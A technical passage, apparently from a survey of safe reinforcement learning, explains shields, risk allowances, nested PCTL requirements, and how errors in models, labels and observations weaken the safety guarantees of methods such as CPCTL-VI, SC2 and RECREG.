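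The shielded agent kept to the permitted risk in every task. In the bomb and bridge grids it also reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield. It was much slower only in the bridge grids, where the unshielded agent went straight for the goal and the shielded one had to find the bridge or a way round the lava.

Two established methods for constrained reinforcement learning did worse. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty for violations during training, and CPO restricts each policy update. Both seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned good rewards across the tasks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that the strict limits were the cause, and repeated part of the comparison with a permitted risk of 0.5. In the small bomb grid and in media streaming, CPO then found the best policy, though much more slowly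 than the shielded agent, while PPO-Lagrangian still failed. In the other tasks they retried, neither method converged within a million steps.

The comparison favours the shield because it starts with a model of every danger, while the other two methods have to discover the dangers by encountering them. Still, the comparison shows that a strict limit need not prevent learning when such a model exists.

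### Requirements about the risk still ahead

An allowance handles one requirement of the form P≥δ[G ¬collision]. The safety fragment also contains nested formulas, such as

P≥0.95[G P≥0.93[G ¬collision]].

This requires that, with probability at least 0.95, the car never enters a state from which its probability of avoiding a collision is below 0.93. Fast+brake fails because that probability is only 0.9194 in the near state, which the car enters too often. A car passes if it always brakes and drives fast only until its first approach. Because it drives slowly from then on, its probability of avoiding a collision when it first comes near is 0.9383. This is above 0.93, so only a collision violates the requirement, and the car avoids one with probability 0.9753.

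The inner probability thus depends on what the same policy does later. In some uses of model checking, each P in a formula may refer to a different policy, but an agent has only one. Finding a policy that satisfies a given formula is called *synthesis*, and Ohlmann and colleagues collect known results on its difficulty.

| Requirement | Policies may use | Does an algorithm for synthesis exist? |
|---|---|---|
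| Several limits of the form P≥p[G ¬a], joined by ∧ | memory and chance | yes, by linear programming |
| Any PCTL formula | neither | yes, but the problem is NP-complete |
| Safe PCTL | chance only | yes, but the problem is NP-hard |
| Co-safe PCTL, the mirror image of safe PCTL | memory and chance | yes, in triple exponential time |
| Safe PCTL | memory and chance | unknown |
| Any PCTL formula | memory and chance | unknown |
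| PCTL with step limits such as U≤n | memory and chance | no |

The last row concerns the logic as a whole. Value iteration can easily check a single limit over 30 steps, but no algorithm can decide every formula that combines such limits with nesting. The proof of this does not carry over to PCTL without step limits, so the questions in the two rows above are still open.

### The safest policy can fail

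Choosing the policy that is safest overall does not always solve a nested formula. Ohlmann and colleagues give a counterexample that amounts to a choice between two routes. On route A, half of the runs are safe from then on, and the other half reach a place from which an accident happens with probability ½. On route B, two thirds of the runs are safe and one third end in an accident immediately. Route A is safer overall, with an accident probability of ¼ against ⅓.

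The requirement is P≥7/12[G P≥7/12[G ¬accident]]. On route A, half of the runs reach a place where the probability of staying safe is ½, which is less than 7/12, so only half satisfy the inner condition throughout. On route B, two thirds do, so only route B satisfies the requirement.

A nested formula limits how often the agent gets into a precarious position, but the agent may meet this limit by accepting more accidents. An owner who cares about both precarious positions and accidents can add an ordinary limit, such as P≥0.7[G ¬accident]. Route A fails the nested formula, and route B fails the ordinary limit. An agent that chooses between them at random, taking route A with probability 0.45, satisfies both, with a probability of 0.592 for the nested formula and 0.704 for the ordinary limit.

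### A fragment with an algorithm

Since synthesis for all of safe PCTL remains an open problem, Ohlmann and colleagues define a smaller fragment, *continuing PCTL* (CPCTL). It drops "or" and the next-step operator X, and it allows W only in the form Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂), so Φ₁ must still hold when Φ₂ ends the obligation. It keeps G, "and", and nesting to any depth. A rule that forbids speeding in a marked zone contains an "or", but the modeller can avoid it by giving the forbidden combination its own label. The nested formula about risky next steps from the section on the safety fragment contains an X, so it is not in CPCTL.

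These restrictions ensure that an agent can always satisfy a formula by keeping certain plain labels true forever. For the nested collision formula, the label is ¬collision. A car that is certain never to collide satisfies the inner condition in every state, and therefore the whole formula. This gives an algorithm a safe starting point. The argument fails for formulas with X, because a requirement on the next state implies nothing about the current state's labels.

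Ohlmann and colleagues then extend the allowance to every part of the formula. In each state, the agent keeps a promised probability for each path formula and a yes-or-no promise for each state formula. For G ¬collision, the promised probability is 1 minus the allowance, so the car that starts with an allowance of 0.03 has a promised probability of 0.97, which changes to 0.925 in near and 0.9737 back in far.

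The promises must meet local conditions. The agent may promise a label only in states where it holds, and P≥0.93[φ] only where the promised probability of φ is at least 0.93. For a formula G Φ, the promised probability must be 0 where the agent does not promise Φ, and elsewhere it may not exceed its average over the next states. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that if these conditions hold in every state the agent can reach, all the promises are true. A computer can therefore establish a nested requirement about infinite runs by checking one step at a time. The theorem covers all of safe PCTL, and the restriction to CPCTL is needed only for finding suitable promises.

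### Value iteration on sets of promises

A single best value per state is no longer enough, because raising the probability of meeting one condition can lower the probability of meeting another. At the start of the two-route example, the agent can promise a probability of 0.75 for avoiding an accident and 0.5 for the outer condition, or 0.667 for both, but not 0.75 and 0.667 together. The algorithm, CPCTL-VI, therefore stores a set of these combinations for each state and discards one only if another is at least as good in every respect.

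The algorithm starts from states, such as arrived, in which the agent can keep the required labels true with probability 1. Each pass works out which combinations the agent can guarantee one step earlier. Every stored combination is achievable, so the algorithm can stop as soon as one meets all the thresholds at the start state. It can then construct a policy with memory that achieves that combination.

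For a single requirement P≥δ[G ¬collision], this is the lower sequence of interval iteration. If δ is exactly the probability that slow+brake achieves, about 0.9877, the values approach the threshold but never reach it, and the algorithm runs forever although a suitable policy exists. Ohlmann and colleagues exclude such cases with a generalised form of Slater's condition, which requires some policy to still satisfy the formula if every threshold were slightly higher. Under this condition, the algorithm succeeds after finitely many passes.

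The published loop stops only if it succeeds. With δ = 0.99, which no policy can meet in the car model, it would also run forever, and the owner couldn't tell whether the requirement was impossible or the computation was just slow. For a single requirement, the owner can tell from the upper sequence of interval iteration, but CPCTL-VI has no equivalent.

Ohlmann and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small grids, of 7 × 7 and 9 × 10 cells, where a robot must reach a goal without sliding off the edge. They maximised the probability of never entering a cell from which the chance of avoiding the edge is below 0.6. On the smaller grid, the best policy took the right-hand corridor. As in the two-route example, this made a fall more likely overall but kept the robot out of the most dangerous cells more often. They had no other algorithm to compare it with and report no running times.

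### Learning under nested requirements

CPCTL-VI finds a policy that satisfies the formula but ignores the reward. In 2026, *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli) combined the promises with a learning agent. The method first computes a set of promises for each state, so that the agent can keep any promise in a set by passing on other promises from these sets to the next states. PPO then chooses a probability distribution over actions, together with the promises for the next states.

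A neural network will often propose a choice that breaks the conditions. The shield then mixes the proposal with a choice known to be safe, weighting the proposal so that the mixture satisfies the conditions. It therefore limits how often the agent takes an action instead of forbidding it, much as the car may drive fast with probability 0.35 on its third visit to far.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the formula both during and after training. They also prove that the best policy in the model with promises is the best of all policies that satisfy the formula. PPO may not find that policy, so the optimality result describes the ideal algorithm, but the safety result also holds for the imperfect policies PPO produces during training.

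The experiments use media streaming, the large colour bomb grid and two sizes of Pac-Man, the larger with over 100,000 states even without the coins. The requirement is

P≥q[G P≥0.6[G ¬unsafe]],

with q = 0.5 or q = 0.9. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues interpret a state that fails the inner condition as one where a human might have to take over, so q is the lowest acceptable probability of never needing a human.

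These limits are loose. The starting state must satisfy the inner condition, so with q = 0.5 the agent may reach an unsafe state with probability up to 0.4. With q = 0.9 the limit falls to 0.1, because a run that reaches an unsafe state also breaks the inner condition. The main 2025 experiments, which used a single allowance, permitted a probability of at most 0.05.

The published results are reward curves for the two values of q, averaged over three training runs (five for Pac-Man). They include no comparison with another method and no count of violations, so the evidence for safety is the proof. The proof assumes a finite model whose transition probabilities are known wherever they affect safety, and the code must compute the promises correctly. The curves show that PPO can learn with such a shield in place, but not how much less reward it earns under the nested requirement than under an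 ordinary limit on the same risk.

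## Errors in the model, the labels and the observations

The proofs behind shields and allowances assume that the modeller knows the transition probabilities. The collision probability of slow+brake, 0.0123, is calculated from a four-row table. It applies to a real car only if the brakes fail as often as the table lists, the label "collision" covers every real collision, and the car can tell whether it is near another vehicle. Interval iteration bounds the numerical error, but it cannot detect a wrong number in the table.

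### How an error grows with the horizon

If the brakes fail on one approach in ten instead of one in twenty, slow+brake collides with probability 0.0244, about twice the computed risk. For larger models, a general bound on such errors uses the *total variation distance* between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of next states. In the brake example, the table's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 and the real ones are 0.9 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.05.

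Suppose this distance is at most η for every action in every state. If the model and the real system start in the same state and follow the same policy, their random outcomes can be paired so that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − η. The same pairing works at each later step until they separate, so the probability that they separate within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ ≤ nη. Runs that stay together for all n steps agree on whether a collision occurs, so the two collision probabilities over n steps differ by at most nη. Goodall and Belardinelli prove the same bound by induction in *RECREG*.

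With η = 0.001 and 200 steps, the bound is 0.2, and the real error can come close to it. If a model contains no collisions but the real vehicle has a 0.001 probability of colliding at each step, the model gives a risk of 0 and the true risk is 0.18.

For trips that end, the average number of steps can replace n, because the two runs can separate only while the car is on the road. Trips under slow+brake average 2.72 steps in the model, so with η = 0.001 the true risk is at most 0.0123 + 0.0027 = 0.015. This bound establishes a threshold of 0.98, but not 0.987.

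Shortening the horizon from 200 steps to 20 also lowers the bound on the error from 0.2 to 0.02. The result then covers only those 20 steps, and over a longer run both the error and the permitted risk add up.

### Intervals instead of single numbers

Most transition probabilities come from data, and more data makes them more precise. Suppose the 0.05 for the brakes comes from 400 test approaches, of which 20 ended in a collision. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure probability then runs from about 0.03 to 0.076.

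An *interval MDP* gives each transition probability as a range instead of a single number. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention these models, which they call uncertain or robust Markov models, as a way to represent the uncertainty from building a model from data. Value iteration can find the worst case with one extra step. Before averaging the values of the next states, it shifts as much probability as the intervals allow to the states with the lowest probability of staying safe.

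| What the intervals allow | Highest collision probability under slow+brake |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 0.0123 |
| Brakes fail with probability 0.03 to 0.076 | 0.0186 |
| In addition, "slow" leads to near with probability 0.08 to 0.12, and to arrived correspondingly less or more often | 0.0234 |

Slow+brake still meets a threshold of 0.98 in the worst case if only the brakes are uncertain, but it may fall short when both intervals are included, even though the central estimates are unchanged.

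The collision risk is at most 0.0234 if both intervals contain the true values. If each interval does so with 95 per cent confidence, both do with at least 90 per cent confidence. This bound can be too high when worn tyres affect several states, because the usual check uses the worst value for each state separately, even if no single degree of wear could produce them all.

Intervals do not help with transitions missing from the model. Proma and colleagues describe the warehouse vehicle's surroundings with four yes-or-no features, which gives 16 situations. In their illustration, tests never produced the four situations in which the vehicle passes through a door with an obstacle in its path, so the model leaves them out. They acknowledge that this may omit rare but critical situations. By the rule for clean runs, a transition that never occurs in 3,000 trials may still have a probability of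 0.001, the same value of η at which a risk of nearly 0.2 over 200 steps could go undetected.

### Learning the model while using it

*RECREG* is a shield for agents that start without transition probabilities. It trains a task policy to pursue the reward and a backup policy to minimize the probability of a violation. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy. If this risk is below the limit for the current step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

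The limits for all steps add up to at most the permitted risk, ε. They can be equal in a run of fixed length but must shrink in an infinite run. With ε = 0.05, one suggested sequence starts at 0.03 and falls to three in a million by the hundredth step.

Goodall and Belardinelli state that the total risk is then at most ε, provided that the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε. Their proof omits the risk that the backup policy takes before the task policy first acts. Suppose ε is 0.01, divided equally among ten steps, and every run must begin with a move that crashes with probability 0.009. The shield leaves that move to the backup policy and then permits nine optional moves with a risk of 0.00099 each, so the total risk is about 0.018. The theorem holds if the backup policy's risk from the start and the per-step limits add up to at most ε.

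There are three ways to check an action. The *exact* mode assumes known transition probabilities and can enforce the limits from the first training run. The *model-based* mode estimates each probability from how often the transition has occurred, then checks the action on the estimated model. The *model-free* mode learns the risk of each action directly from observed outcomes. Its guarantee holds only in the limit, as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

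All three modes assume that if an action's risk over an infinite horizon exceeds the limit, its risk over some finite number of steps, H, does too. This is plausible for a car that can no longer stop in time or a submarine that is running out of oxygen, but less so for risks that accumulate slowly. A vehicle with a 0.0001 probability of crashing at every step will eventually crash, but its risk over 30 steps is only about 0.003, so it would pass a limit of 0.01. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest raising H until the agent is as safe as required.

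In the model-based mode, the shield must leave a margin for errors in the estimated model. If the margin is m, the total variation distance between the estimated and true transition probabilities must be at most m/H to keep the error over H steps within m. The number of visits needed for each action in each state grows with (H/m)² and with the number of states. For the car's four states, with H = 30, m = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, the standard inequality gives about 35 million visits. The car would have to keep its speed near another vehicle 35 million times and would collide about 7 million times, so this training is possible only in a simulator.

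The model-based shield can solve the estimated model exactly or sample runs from it. Sampling adds a second error to the one already in the estimated model. To keep the sampling error within 0.005 with 99 per cent confidence, the shield needs about 106,000 runs per check. The published proof includes only half the possible model error, so its margin is slightly too small when the shield samples.

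In practice, equal limits are usually too strict, so Goodall and Belardinelli describe a running budget from which the shield subtracts only the probability of a violation in the next step. The theorem does not cover this rule. For example, an action might lead, with probability 0.01, to a state where a crash follows one step later, and otherwise leave the agent where it was. The action's immediate risk is 0, so an agent with a budget above 0.01 could repeat it indefinitely.

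### What RECREG achieved

The main experiments use small tasks like those for risk allowances. The table shows the share of the last 100 training runs that had no violation, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Task | Required | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.961 | 0.985 |
| Bridge, version 1 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Bridge, version 2 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
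| Colour bomb, version 1, first rule | 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| Colour bomb, version 1, second rule | 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Colour bomb, version 2, first rule | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Colour bomb, version 2, second rule | 0.99 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| Colour bomb, version 2, third rule | 0.99 | 0.979 | 0.996 |
| Pac-Man, small maze | 0.99 | 0.894 | 0.984 |

Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that both modes consistently reach the required safety in almost all cases. By the averages in the table, each mode falls short in four of the nine tasks, though some of the gaps are within the margin of error. All but one of the shortfalls are in version 2 of the colour bomb grid and in *Pac-Man*, and all are at a threshold of 0.99. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the shortfalls to difficulties with estimation and exploration in larger state spaces.

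In *Pac-Man*, having to learn the model made it harder to achieve both safety and a high reward. The model-free agent earned a reward of 0.912 but violated the requirement in more than 10 per cent of runs, ten times the permitted rate. The model-based agent was much safer but earned only 0.063. The exact mode, which used known transition probabilities, reached a safety of 0.997 and a reward of 0.995.

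Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. In all four tasks, the exact mode also earned more reward than the shield. They attribute this to the allowances, which give the other method's agent more choices to learn about. In media streaming, however, the exact mode's safety was 0.951, slightly below the required 0.96.

### Imagined runs from a learned model

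A video game played from screen images has too many states for a table of visit counts. In their 2023 paper on Atari games, Goodall and Belardinelli instead used a *world model*, a neural network that compresses the images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. The shield uses this network to simulate many runs, and if too many of them contain a violation, a backup policy takes over.

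About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence. This calculation assumes that the runs come from the true environment, and a bound for the learned model was left to later work. *RECREG* supplies such a bound for small models with a finite number of states, but there is still no comparable visit count that would establish the accuracy of a world model.

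Imagined runs for training are usually short, around 15 steps, because errors in the world model compound. The 2023 shield therefore adds a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the danger beyond the end of the imagined run. This helps when an early step makes a much later accident unavoidable, like stepping on a conveyor belt that ends in acid. But the critic's estimate is also learned and can be wrong.

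The 2026 work includes a version of *RECREG* with a newer world model. This version uses 512 imagined runs per check and a limit of 0.01, so an action can pass with violations in up to five runs. Even with a perfect world model, an action with twice the permitted risk would pass about 6 per cent of the time if the check relied on these runs alone.

In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine that must not be hit, run out of oxygen or surface without a rescued diver. *RECREG* had a violation rate of 0.00044, compared with 0.00042 for the earlier approximate shield and 0.00053 for an agent without a shield. It also had the highest score. If these are rates per step, *RECREG* averaged one violation about every 2,300 steps, in games of up to 27,000 steps.

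### What counts as a collision

A model with perfect probabilities can still give the wrong answer if its labels are wrong. The label "collision" has to be defined by something the model records, such as the distance between two vehicles, and someone has to choose the threshold. Proma and colleagues require the vehicle to stay far enough from moving objects that it can still stop when it and the object approach each other at full speed. A smaller distance would lower the computed risk without making the vehicle any safer.

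Rounding adds another error. If a model records positions along a road to the nearest metre, each position can be wrong by up to half a metre, and the distance between two vehicles by up to a metre. To catch every real distance below 2 metres, the label has to cover all recorded distances below 3 metres. It then includes some harmless situations and overstates the risk, which is safer than understating it.

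Time steps cause a similar problem. Two vehicles driving towards each other in the same lane may swap places between steps. No recorded state has them in the same place, so G ¬collision holds on the model's path although the real vehicles have crashed. A shorter time step reduces this problem, as does a label that depends on the movement between two states.

When an agent learns from experience, the labels often come from a sensor or an expert. In the Atari experiments, experts decided which game states count as unsafe. If a bumper sensor misses one contact in ten, about a tenth of the collisions are absent from the data, and any model estimated from that data understates the risk accordingly. If the missed contacts are mostly scrapes along a kerb, the data give the shield no basis for blocking them, and an agent that gains time by driving close to the kerb will learn to do so. The true probability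 of a contact is at most the probability of a labelled contact plus that of an unlabelled one. The second probability has to be estimated through an independent check, such as inspecting the car for damage after a sample of trips.

### Agents that cannot see the whole state

So far, the car's sensor has always correctly detected whether another vehicle is near. Suppose the car follows slow+brake, but on each visit to near its sensor has an independent 10% chance of missing the other vehicle, in which case the car keeps its speed. Its collision probability rises from 0.0123 to 0.0157, so it no longer meets a threshold of 0.985. The model can include a measured error rate like any other probability. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a framework that does this for perception by neural networks, with applications to mobile robots and driver-attention monitoring.

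A single error rate is not enough when the agent can learn something from past observations. Suppose the car is in thick fog and knows only that it is still on the road. It can drive carefully, which means "slow" in far and "brake" in near, or boldly, which means "fast" in far and "keep" in near. It can't combine "fast" in far with "brake" in near, because it would have to tell the two states apart.

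A car in this situation has a *belief*, a probability for each state given everything it has observed and done. It starts in far. If it drives carefully for one step and is still on the road, the probability that it is now near another vehicle is 0.1/0.6, or one in six. If it drives boldly now and carefully afterwards, its risk is

5/6 × 0.0247 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.054.

If the shield computed the risk as if the car were still in far, it would get 0.0247, which is below the limit of 0.03, and permit bold driving. It has to use the belief instead. Agents that can't fully observe the state are modeled with *partially observable MDPs*, which usually have infinitely many possible beliefs.

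*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this difficulty by requiring that the agent reach a bad state with probability 0. Whether an agent meets this requirement depends only on which states are possible, not on how probable each one is. The shield therefore keeps a set of possible states, the *belief support*, and updates it after every action and observation. It permits an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, the agent can still stay safe from the updated set.

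Suppose the car's brakes never fail. At the start, the shield permits both careful and bold driving. After the first step, the set contains both far and near. Bold driving could cause a collision in near, so the shield now permits only careful driving.

This method needs a list of the possible transitions but not their probabilities, so errors in the probabilities don't affect it. To guarantee that the agent avoids bad states, the list must contain every real transition. Extra transitions only make the shield more cautious. If the agent must also reach a goal with probability 1, the list has to match the real transitions exactly, and the agent has to keep trying every permitted action.

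Carr and colleagues combined these shields with several deep learning algorithms on six grid tasks. Agents given the set of possible states but no shield sometimes still made unsafe choices after training. Shielded agents stayed safe and often learned faster. In the *Snake* experiments, agents trained with a shield often crashed more once it was removed. Carr and colleagues found that removing the shield gradually can preserve the better performance, because the agent learns to imitate the shield.

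The later *Seaquest* agent also sees only part of the state. Its world model uses a recurrent network to summarise past images, and the shield samples imagined runs starting from that summary. The shield can therefore work with a positive risk limit and without a list of transitions, but it has no guarantee comparable to that of Carr and colleagues. Combining a positive limit with a guarantee requires probabilities for the transitions and the sensor readings, and a calculation over beliefs. Carr and colleagues note that no algorithm can find the best policy over beliefs in every case, even when the model is fully known.

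### How small a risk the calculation can support

The main argument for using these specifications despite the errors is that their assumptions are explicit, unlike those behind a collision penalty in a reward function. Engineers can test the assumptions by measuring how often the brakes fail, searching for missing transitions and inspecting the labels. After an accident, they can also compare what happened with the model to find out which assumption was wrong.

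Varying one number in the model also shows how wrong that assumption can be before the conclusion changes. With the other numbers fixed, slow+brake meets a threshold of 0.98 if the brakes fail on at most 8.2 per cent of approaches, compared with 5 per cent in the table. It remains the safest policy until they fail on about one approach in six. An error can therefore make the exact probabilities wrong without changing the ranking of the policies.

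The argument is much weaker when the permitted risk 1 − δ is very small. The general bound supports a permitted risk of 0.0001 over 200 steps only if η is well below 0.0000005. Ruling out even one unseen transition of that probability would take about 6 million trials of the action with no new transition appearing. If the sensor that supplies the labels misses one contact in every 5,000 runs, the unlabelled contacts alone add a risk of 0.0002 per run, twice the permitted amount.

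The blood bank's lowest achievable stockout probability, about 3 in 10 billion, is correct for the model, but the demand figures leave out events such as an epidemic or a closed motorway. If such an event caused a stockout just once in a million periods, the true risk would be thousands of times higher.
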